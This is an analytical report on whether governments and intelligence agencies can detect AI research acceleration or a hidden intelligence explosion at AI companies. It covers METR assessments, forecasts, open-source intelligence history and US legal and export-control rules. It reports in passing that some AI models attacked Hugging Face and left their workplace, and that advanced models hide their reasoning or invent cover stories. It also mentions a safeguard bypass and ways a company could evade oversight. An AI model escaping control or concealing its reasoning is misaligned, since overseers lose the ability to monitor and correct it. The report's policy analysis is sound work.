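Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 80%. If computing costs rise to $18 billion the next year and other spending stays the same, the share rises to 90%. The company's accounts would look the same whether it had put thousands of AI agents to work or paid for one much larger training run.

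Better data might not settle the matter. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate nearly every research task and still advance at the same pace because people have to set the direction. Automating that last task might then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing any of the measures. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and could understate automation if they feared government intervention.

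### What companies have published about their own speed-up

Some companies publish figures on coding, but these don't measure research speed. Chan and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates half of its new code. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time, and every result needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double the team's output. The team might write far more code, but much of the extra would be wasted. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to use Anthropic's coding figure for the second quarter of 2026 to estimate how much faster its researchers had become, but he noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

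Anthropic has published the most, but its statements in 2026 were hard to interpret. Its February risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists unpublished material that Anthropic had shared with METR, including results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

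In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model's ability to accelerate internal research was "in line with current trends". That statement would be true even if the trend had already become much steeper. In early November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold requires progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and a plausible case that AI caused the increase. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

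Cotra based this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising by about 15 points a year. From October 2025 they rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

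The low end of that range is almost no acceleration, so the doubling isn't certain. If METR's central estimate is right, though, outsiders missed the change for most of a year. IFP reports that as of August 2026, ten months after the acceleration began, Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. The two measures differ somewhat, since Epoch tracks the whole industry and METR studied one company, but an agency without special access would have used Epoch's.

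Professional forecasters also missed the acceleration. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. By then they had begun using estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers inside AI companies. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the acceleration "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would arrive before 2029. After the report, all of the forecasters thought it would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. One company's decision to give METR inside access changed their minds more than months of public data had.

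An outsider with a fixed delay also misses more when progress is faster. Being three months behind means missing about 4 points of progress at a rate of 15 points a year, and about 7 at 29 points a year.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. Much less was redacted from METR's earlier study of AI agents inside four companies. That study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It was about the risk of agents escaping control, which gives competitors less to copy.

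### Could a company hide an intelligence explosion?

The Effective Altruism Forum post on secret intelligence explosions argues that a company might widen the internal gap on purpose. Its author thinks this somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

The post gives several motives for secrecy. A company that uses its best models mainly to improve its own research has less reason to sell them. It may want to stop competitors from racing harder, or to keep foreign states from stealing a system that would let them catch up quickly. It might also fear that its own government would shut it down or take it over. The government might press for secrecy too, because it regards the system as a military advantage.

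People dislike working on large secret projects, and the security rules normally slow them down and drive them away. The post describes a hypothetical researcher on a secret North Korean weapons project who can't leave the site for years, takes frequent lie detector tests and has every conversation monitored. The author expects such rules to cause few of these problems with AI workers, which have no rights, and whose operators can record everything they do and erase their memories. The company could also use AI to watch its human staff for signs of whistleblowing.

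The post considers five objections, and the events of 2026 bear on most of them.

Training might require constant contact with customers, which would force a company to release its latest model. The post does not specifically address this objection. Model 2 weakens it, because Anthropic built a model stronger than its public ones without planning to release it. However, customers of its earlier models may still have supplied useful data.

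Buildings are hard to hide, but the satellite evidence showed that they reveal little about what the computers inside are doing. The post adds that outsiders might notice a company has far more computing power than its public models need. Its author doubts they could tell, because they would have to know how much computing power each model uses and how many people use it. The company could also serve customers with small models that need little computing power and use the rest for research.

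One objection to secrecy is that investors want to know what they're paying for. The author replies that a company could sell weaker models, and also sell limited access to its stronger ones to a few rich industries, such as quantitative finance. Private investors have also funded enormous projects before, including the Channel Tunnel, which cost about $21 billion in today's money. So far the objection has held up better than the reply, because Anthropic sought money from the public and said in its filing that dramatic acceleration might be imminent.

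Leaks become more likely as more people know a secret. The author argues that an AI workforce would mean fewer people, but that hadn't happened by late 2026, when two dozen people were willing to talk to Axios. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a public letter asking the US government to help build the tools to pace automated AI development, according to IFP. AI workers were also harder to contain than the post assumed. It listed their inability to leave the workplace as an advantage, but the models that attacked Hugging Face did leave it. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story, so recording everything they write may not reveal what they are doing.

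Foreign spies might learn the secret anyway. The post accepts that this makes secrecy less attractive to governments but has no specific answer to it. This hardly affects the author's main worry, because a foreign agency that learned the secret would have no obvious reason to tell the American public.

Companies have so far disclosed that research is speeding up but withheld most of the details. A company could still keep such a speedup secret if the decisive stage lasted only a few months, because it would need to keep quiet for less time than OpenAI did about o1.

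### Telling a leak from hype

News of a leak spreads quickly. *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarized the Axios story 44 minutes after it appeared. Any foreign agency that follows the Chinese press could have known that morning what the employees had said, though it would still have had to decide whether to believe them.

When a company warns that its model is too powerful to release, it also advertises the model. Anthropic's statement about imminent acceleration appeared in a document for people deciding whether to buy its shares. The statement may well be true, and a false one there would carry legal risk, but a reader has reason to discount it.

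A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has doubled a company's research speed. If it has, a story about astonishing internal models is 90% likely to appear. If it hasn't, hype makes a similar story 60% likely anyway. After reading the story, the analyst should raise the estimate only to 14%:

0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

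If such stories appeared only 5% of the time when nothing had happened, the same story would raise the estimate to 67%. So every exaggerated claim makes later true ones less useful. One commenter on the forum post suggested that a company could plant false leaks about intelligence explosions so that nobody would believe a real one, but had no good evidence that any company had done so.

The post's author asked what an employee would have to reveal to convince the public. Another commenter answered that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own, or a large set of internal messages and papers. The author came to think that employees could make credible claims if they decided in advance what evidence they would need and whom they would contact. The two dozen Axios sources offered testimony without documents. That many people are less likely than one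 person to be mistaken or to be promoting their employer, but they may all have heard the same internal rumours.

METR's assessment is more credible than a leak or a company statement because an outside group saw the data and identified what it couldn't publish. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. This conclusion is a large part of the case that AI caused the acceleration, but readers can't check it because, according to 新智元, the public version omits the supporting evidence.

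## Do agencies notice and understand what is public?

For public information to inform a government, agency analysts have to collect it, notice the part that matters, understand it, and get decision-makers to believe them. If any of these steps fails, the government stays uninformed, however much AI companies publish.

### Four steps from publication to decision

Collecting public information is the easiest step. Keeley (2024), writing for former intelligence officers, argues that once classified material appears in a newspaper, every foreign service has it, "because they all read the press". Agencies still need tools to store, search and translate what they gather, and they have to save web pages before their owners change or delete them.

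Whether an agency notices public information about AI depends mainly on its priorities. An analyst assigned to follow missile tests won't spend an afternoon reading machine-learning papers, even if the agency's database contains all of them.

Agencies need technical staff to understand what is public. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. It said in the same document that this figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. A reader who missed that sentence would badly underestimate the cost of building such a model.

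Decision-makers will believe findings from public information only if they trust unclassified sources. They may give less weight to a precise estimate from a public website than to a vague one marked secret. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who became a leading CIA analyst, described three ways a warning can fail after analysts have written it: policymakers may not read it, may read it without believing it, or may believe it without acting on it.

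Small weaknesses add up. Suppose each step works 80% of the time once the earlier ones have worked. A given publication then informs a decision only 41% of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Repetition makes an agency more likely to notice and understand a conclusion. If three publications point to the same conclusion and their chances are independent, the agency will notice and understand at least one of them 79% of the time. But their chances usually aren't independent, because an agency with nobody who can read a machine-learning paper will misread all three.

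AI tools should make the first three steps easier. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) notes in its annual threat assessment that AI lets analysts make sense of immense datasets quickly. An agency could have a model read every new AI paper on the day it appears, but someone senior would still have to believe the result.

### What Yale academics found in 1951

The classic evidence of what can be learned from open sources comes from the Korean War. The CIA wanted to know how strong the United States looked to Moscow. In June 1951 William Langer, who ran the office that wrote the agency's forecasts, proposed paying outsiders with no access to classified material to write an imaginary Soviet estimate of US forces. In *The Yale Report*, Kent describes what happened next.

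William Dunham, a Yale historian, recruited 15 researchers from history, biology, chemistry, classics, English, mathematics and physics. A few had worked in naval intelligence during the war. They started in late June and finished by September 1. The work took 99 person-weeks, or a little under two years for one person. Their report ran to 627 pages.

Using only unclassified printed material, the team found the locations of some 251 army units, from an infantry division in Darmstadt to an anti-aircraft battalion in the Panama Canal Zone. It wrote about 100 pages on the Air Force's planes alone, and listed 14 laboratories that worked on biological weapons or related research, half of them at universities. It also correctly identified the first Navy unit able to deliver an atomic bomb, a fact the Navy had classified as secret.

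The team did much worse on the size of the nuclear stockpile, which Kent called the country's "first-ranking secret". It estimated between 600 and 2,400 bombs, most likely about 1,500 of the size dropped on Hiroshima. The US government later disclosed that it had 438 warheads in 1951, so even the lowest estimate was more than a third too high, though many of the warheads were more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. The CIA also commissioned a companion study of how Moscow saw American intentions, but the agency had trouble finding experts willing to write it, and Kent found the result disappointing.

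The best-known figure about the Yale study, 95%, is a mistake. Kent had skimmed the conclusions when the CIA's director, Walter Bedell Smith, asked him about them at a social gathering, and he guessed that the report was "probably about 90 percent correct". Kent assumed that Smith passed this on to President Truman, who told a press conference in October that 95% of "our secret information" had appeared in newspapers and magazines. The Harvard Crimson's *Eli Experts Asked Truman to Order Press Restraints* (1951) repeated the claim as a finding by Yale's experts.

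Kent and Truman were talking about different quantities. Suppose the team made 1,000 statements and got 900 right. Its report would be 90% correct, but if the government held 10,000 facts about its forces, the report would contain only 9% of them. Truman's version also implied that journalists had exposed secrets, whereas Kent found that officials had released practically all of the material themselves, formally or informally.

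The misunderstanding had consequences. Truman had just signed an executive order tightening the handling of classified information, and he told reporters he hadn't signed it until he got the Yale survey. After the press protested, the White House quickly explained that publishers could assume material from qualified officials was safe to print. When newspaper editors asked Yale for copies of the study, Dunham consulted the CIA, which told him to say that the government now had it and Yale had no control over it, according to the CIA's *Daily Staff Meeting* (1951). Kent's account of the affair stayed secret until the 1990s.

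The study influenced some of its intended readers. Kent reports that military intelligence officers came to accept that even a service far less expert than the Soviet one could know a great deal about American forces. The study is strong evidence of what a foreign agency could have learned, but nobody involved checked what Soviet analysts had actually read or believed. Its results resemble those for AI, where outsiders can estimate the size of a data center but not the ability of an unreleased model.

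### China's system for reading foreign science

China has institutions that do as their regular work what the Yale team did for one summer. In *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi describe a state-run system, dating from the 1950s, that gathers foreign science and technology from public sources and passes it to Chinese researchers and officials. The book relies heavily on Chinese-language publications, so it is also an example of open-source intelligence.

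Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang compared the Chinese and American approaches in *China's STI Operations* (2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argue that China turns to open sources first for intelligence, and that its leaders pay close attention to the results. In the United States, open sources mainly support classified reporting, and foreign science has a lower priority. If they are right, China has an advantage in noticing and believing, the two steps that depend least on technology.

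A 1991 Chinese manual for people who collect foreign military research gives a similar impression. In *Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence*, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao wrote that collectors could get 80% or more of the intelligence they needed from public material, and would need special means for the rest. This figure has the same weakness as Truman's, because it counts pieces of information without weighing their value. The nuclear stockpile, for example, was a single number in the 627 pages from Yale. The missing 20% may include the most valuable information.

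The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025) concluded that China speeds up its science and technology through both "licit and illicit means", including investment, international collaboration, hacking and theft. The Chinese government evidently doesn't rely on publications alone, since it would have little reason to steal technology that it could reproduce from them.

None of these works tests how well the system follows frontier AI. The manual shows what collectors were taught, and the two American studies describe an organisation more than its results. Still, an agency that has collected foreign research for decades is likely to have the tools and the habit to follow AI research. Officials could probably understand it without serious difficulty too, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek employ people who build models close to the frontier and could explain a foreign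 paper to them.

### Complaints about American open-source intelligence

American reviewers have complained for decades that their agencies neglect public sources. In 2005, a presidential commission that examined the failed intelligence on Iraqi weapons recommended that the CIA set up a directorate for open sources. In 2024, ODNI and the CIA published *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024–2026*. Its goals included coordinating how agencies acquire public data, managing collection jointly, and developing a skilled workforce, so the agencies had probably not yet achieved these things.

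One agency may also have a fact that another needs. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) recalls this explanation for the failure to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said most of its members felt that the agencies could have prevented the attack if they had talked to each other. The same could happen with AI. If one agency tests models and another tracks chips, the second might never learn that the first has seen a sudden improvement. The House committee also warned that a failure of imagination about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster like 9/11, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

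The agencies' priorities were still in dispute in the summer of 2026. IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026) reports that President Trump's nominee to lead the intelligence agencies argued that they must sharpen their focus on China's economic challenge and on AI. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because nominees tend to promise improvements. In the same month, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). They were criticising the defence against spies rather than the reading of foreign research, although the two jobs may compete for the same China specialists.

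### Did US officials see DeepSeek coming?

DeepSeek's rise is a good test because much of the evidence was public. The company previewed a reasoning model in November 2024 and released V3, with a long technical report, at the end of December. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model.

Investors took a while to react. On January 27, a week after R1 and a month after V3, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry. Investors had large sums at stake and could have read the V3 report in December, but many of them either didn't notice it or didn't see why it mattered.

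The intelligence agencies are harder to judge because their forecasts from before January 2025 are not public. Analysts may have warned about DeepSeek without senior officials taking notice. The President's remark suggests surprise, but politicians also use such phrases to call for action.

The March 2025 threat assessment gives only a hint of what the agencies had noticed. ODNI described a "boom in generative AI" in China, with many new models. But its section on Chinese technology didn't mention DeepSeek, or that the company had nearly caught up with the best American reasoning model on the market. The section called Chinese companies world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance, which were older strengths. It discussed large language models mainly as tools that the Chinese military might use for deception and fake news.

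The unclassified assessment omits much of what agencies know, which explains many of its gaps. Secrecy doesn't explain why it left out DeepSeek, though, because naming a company whose model anyone could download would have exposed no secret source. ODNI may have preferred to write about countries rather than companies. The omission therefore doesn't prove that agencies missed DeepSeek, but the assessment is no evidence that they anticipated it.

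### The threat assessment of March 2026

A year later, ODNI gave AI a much larger place in its assessment than in 2024 or 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). ODNI called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". It wrote that China aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030, and that armies had already used AI to influence targeting in recent conflicts.

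The section on AI is nevertheless vague. It names no Chinese AI company or model and doesn't estimate how far China is behind, although public estimates already existed. It also doesn't mention AI research automation. Other parts of the same document are far more precise:

| Subject | What ODNI's 2026 assessment gives |
|---|---|
| Missiles that could threaten the United States | More than 3,000 now, and more than 16,000 by 2035 |
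| Members of al-Qaeda | 15,000 to 28,000 |
| Russian icebreakers | 42, of which 8 are nuclear and 34 diesel-electric |
| Gap between Chinese and American AI | No figure |

Agencies have counted ships and missiles for generations and have agreed methods for doing so, but they have no such tradition for AI models. The assessment's lack of a figure could mean that they had no agreed estimate or chose not to publish one. Either way, members of Congress and the public who relied on the assessment learned less about Chinese AI than they could have from Epoch AI's website.

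Political priorities also affect which threats reach decision-makers, even when analysts understand those threats. In the *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told senators that the assessment followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy. Defense One found almost nothing in the assessment or the hearing about AI in disinformation and election interference, which officials had discussed at length in 2024. It noted that the administration had meanwhile dismantled efforts against misinformation.

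Gabbard's main example of AI in cybercrime, by contrast, suggests that a detailed public report from an AI company can reach the top of the intelligence system within seven months. She described an August 2025 operation in which criminals used an AI tool to extort governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Her description closely matches a case that Anthropic published that month, though US agencies may have had their own information about the operation.

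### Ben Buchanan's trend lines

In March 2025, Ben Buchanan, who had been the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, gave an interview to Ezra Klein of the New York Times. The paper ran it under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", so people could easily take the interview as proof that the government had secret evidence.

Buchanan gave a much more ordinary reason, the trend lines he had seen while in the White House. He argued that one could "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that a transformative technology was coming soon. Anyone could have drawn similar lines from published test scores and estimates of computing power.

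He may also have known more than the public did. A 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and a White House adviser can see intelligence reports. But his argument doesn't depend on nonpublic information. The interview is good evidence that at least one senior official noticed and understood the public trend, but it doesn't establish that secret information influenced his view.

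Klein asked why the administration had done so little if it expected something so important. Buchanan replied that officials should be humble about acting before they understand what they are doing. He defended export controls on chips as a good early step, and said the administration had built institutions such as the AI Safety Institute to prepare the next team. Depending on how urgent the problem was, this was either sensible caution or Kent's third kind of failure, in which people believe a warning but don't act on it.

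The next administration took office on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Many of the officials who had spent years following AI left the White House that day. Career analysts stay when a president leaves, but they have to start over in persuading the new decision-makers.

### The CIA's briefings for AI companies

On December 8, 2026, the Washington Post reported that the CIA shares some top-secret intelligence about China's AI work with leading American AI companies. The article's opening, quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026), calls this "a significant shift in practice" and says it is meant to help American companies keep their lead.

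The Post's sources were one current and two former US officials, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI work* (2026). One of them said that the CIA had set up a new unit for the briefings. Two said that the briefings go to the main developers of large language models, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. The Post couldn't establish which of these companies receive briefings or how detailed the briefings are. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies either declined or didn't respond. The current official said that Congress knows about the programme.

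The briefings seem to break a long-standing rule against collecting intelligence to give US companies a competitive advantage. President Obama banned the practice in 2014, and President Biden repeated the principle in a 2022 order. The CIA would not explain how the briefings fit with Biden's order. There is a partial precedent from the Cold War, when the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors. But those contractors were building weapons for the government, while AI companies also sell their products around the world.

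The next day, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said that China was "gravely concerned". According to Stan's *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (2026), she accused US agencies of treating competition as a security issue and of stealing trade secrets from other countries. Euronews' *China alarmed by report that the CIA is helping US AI companies* (2026) reports that she also said such moves undermine fair competition. She neither confirmed nor denied that the CIA had learned anything valuable.

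If the report is right, the CIA apparently thinks that its secret sources add something to public ones. AI companies are among the best readers of public AI research. Their engineers can run a Chinese open-weight model the day it comes out and understand the accompanying paper, so a summary of published material would be of little use to them.

This is still weak evidence about how much the secrets are worth. Agencies tend to value what they have worked hard to collect. A top-secret label also reflects the harm that disclosure could do, including to the agency's sources, so a top-secret briefing can contain facts that a careful reader could have learned from public information. US agencies have long briefed companies about cyber threats to their technology, and the current official said it was debatable whether those briefings give firms an edge.

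How much public sources reveal probably varies by subject. Stan lists China's AI strategy, the areas where China is advancing or struggling, and the American technologies that Chinese spies want. Public sources cover much of China's strategy and most of its successes, because Beijing publishes plans and Chinese companies advertise good results. They reveal much less about failures, such as an abandoned training run or an unreliable chip. Learning which technologies Chinese spies want almost always requires secret sources.

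A briefing could also help the CIA with the third step. Company engineers might recognise at once that a stolen or intercepted description of a training method was important, or that it was years old. In the published accounts, information flows only from the CIA to the companies, so it's unclear whether the agency gets this kind of help.

The report is also relevant to what China can learn about American AI. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, along with detailed technical reports. If US agencies need secret sources to follow these companies, Chinese agencies should need them even more to follow American companies that publish neither for their best models.

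## What can an agency learn about AI companies in its own country?

American agencies may legally spy on DeepSeek in ways that they may not spy on OpenAI. Chinese agencies don't follow the rules that protect OpenAI. Spying on the company is a crime under US law, but US courts can do little about an officer who works from Beijing. A foreign agency can therefore use informants and hacking more freely than a home agency can. But the home agency's government can ask companies for access, order them to report, or threaten to block their products.

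### What US agencies may collect at home

The main rules are in Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President Bush amended in 2008. It protects "US persons", which include citizens, permanent residents, and companies incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls them. OpenAI and Anthropic are US persons, but their engineers who hold only work visas are not.

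Agencies may collect information about US persons only under procedures that the attorney general has approved, and only if it falls into one of the order's categories. One category is publicly available information, and another is foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, including about companies. But the order defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations and people, and about international terrorists. Information about how fast Anthropic's models improve doesn't fit that definition. The order also bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.

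Under the Defense Department's manual 5240.01, which covers the NSA, staff may deliberately collect information about a US person, even public information, only if they reasonably believe that an authorised intelligence mission needs it. An NSA analyst therefore can't start a file on Anthropic out of curiosity, even one containing only newspaper articles. The manual doesn't count product names, such as "Boeing 737", as information about a US person. By the same logic, an analyst could presumably write about how well GPT-6.2 Astra finds software flaws without these rules applying.

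The manual treats anything the public can buy or subscribe to as publicly available, so most purchased data falls under the same rules. ODNI's 2024 framework on commercial data adds safeguards for sensitive datasets, mainly those containing a lot of personal information about Americans. Records of employees' movements would probably count as sensitive, but data on chip shipments and building permits normally wouldn't, so a home agency with an authorised purpose can make the same estimates of computing power that Epoch AI makes.

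An agency generally needs a court order to read a company's private messages or enter its computers. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and a company doesn't become either by building a powerful model. The FBI can also get a warrant to look for evidence of a crime. Investigators may learn something about a company's research in either kind of case, for example when they work out what a thief took, but they can't use these powers just to follow AI progress.

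### Britain and China

British agencies also need a warrant to intercept messages or hack computers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister normally issues it and a senior judge has to approve it. Ministers may cite Britain's economic well-being only to obtain information about people outside the British Islands, so they couldn't use that ground to learn what Google DeepMind's researchers in London had achieved. National security is a broader ground. In practice Britain relies on agreements with companies, which give its AI Security Institute early access to some models. The institute is part of the science ministry, not an intelligence agency.

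China's government has much stronger legal powers over its own companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require companies to explain, when regulators inspect them, where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. Those rules don't apply to models never offered to the public, but the intelligence law has no such exception. As written, these laws let Chinese agencies demand all five kinds of information from DeepSeek, including its training methods. The laws don't show how often officials make such demands, or whether they understand the answers.

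### From a reporting duty to a voluntary framework

For a little over a year, the US government also had a right to information about unreleased models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to disclose current and planned training, the results of safety tests, who held the weights, and how the weights were protected. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

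The threshold was high in 2023, but frontier developers now exceed it easily. With the figures used earlier for Colossus 2 (a peak of 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, of which training uses 40%), a company would reach it in about 32 hours:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 2.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 114,000 seconds

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed making the reports quarterly but had not finalized the rule. If the reporting requirement had survived, Anthropic would probably have had to tell the government about Model 2, whether or not it planned to sell the model.

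The government still tests AI models under voluntary agreements. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release, and CAISI, a part of the institute, now does the testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't cover every frontier company or require anyone to make the results public.

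The June 2026 executive order created another voluntary route and gave the NSA a much larger role in it. The agency's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision about a model still under development. If it is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. According to the text in the Federal Register, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence.

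The new order covers less of what an agency needs to follow AI progress than Biden's did, although PPC Land, a trade news site, called it "a full circle" back to Biden's. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report planned training runs and models they might never release. The new order covers only hacking skills, in models that companies choose to submit.

Even with early access to a model, officials would be further behind a company's staff the longer the company kept the model to itself. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company published the model's test results, so officials with a full 30 days of access before publication would have been only 12 days behind. OpenAI had an early version of o1 at least ten months before release, so officials with the same access would have been about nine months behind.

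### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The Commerce Department published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority, since it lets the department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence.

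In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had given the warning and shown a way around the safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon.

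Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Whoever is right about the danger, officials had tested the model themselves for weeks before acting on another company's demonstration, which suggests that an agency with access to a model can still learn something important about it from someone else.

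After two weeks, the Commerce Department allowed selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). GovConWire, which covers government contracting, reports that the decision followed weeks of negotiations and that Anthropic made four commitments, including earlier access for government testers, with help from its technical staff, and fast warnings about significant ways around its safeguards. The threat to Anthropic's sales probably helped officials get better access, though Anthropic presented the changes as closer collaboration.

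Critics from different political camps argue that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. A writer for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, said so when the President signed the June order. He later cited two events as confirmation in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026): the withdrawal of Fable 5, and OpenAI's decision to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few companies at the government's request. Adam Conner makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left. He concedes that no single step creates a licence, but thinks a company will treat a request as an order once it has seen a competitor lose its best products. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on July 9, the day after Axios reported that the administration had approved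 it.

The legal case for a licensing system is weak. A Just Security article on the June order argues that the administration couldn't require approval without a law authorizing it, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. Export law may not provide that authority either. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, and notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to such remote use. But a lawsuit takes months, and a frontier model may be out of date by the time a judge rules, so a company with a product to sell has good reason to comply anyway.

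Conner's description therefore fits models that are about to go on sale. A company that keeps a model for its own researchers needs no approval and has little to fear from a blocked launch. This kind of licensing gives the government the most information about models that everyone else will soon be able to test.

### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the framework for voluntary access by their deadline of August 1, 2026, but nobody has published its terms. The framework is supposed to set out how the government must protect a model during the review, how officials must handle the company's intellectual property, and which partners get early access, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

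On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group also asked which companies take part in the framework and what legal authority it has. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of interest blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Little was legible except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

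The government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement in September, but in late October the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An index that came with the refusal covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

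The government withheld that document partly under Exemption 1, which applies only to classified information. But in August a White House official implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified, while saying that the administration wouldn't necessarily share unclassified material with everyone. Either the framework already contained classified passages that the official didn't mention, or someone classified parts of it later.

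The biggest AI companies know more than the public about the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and on August 4 officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 25 organisations from left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. They argue that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while the rest don't know the rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A small developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will need a review. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy. Some smaller companies did attend the August meeting, however, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

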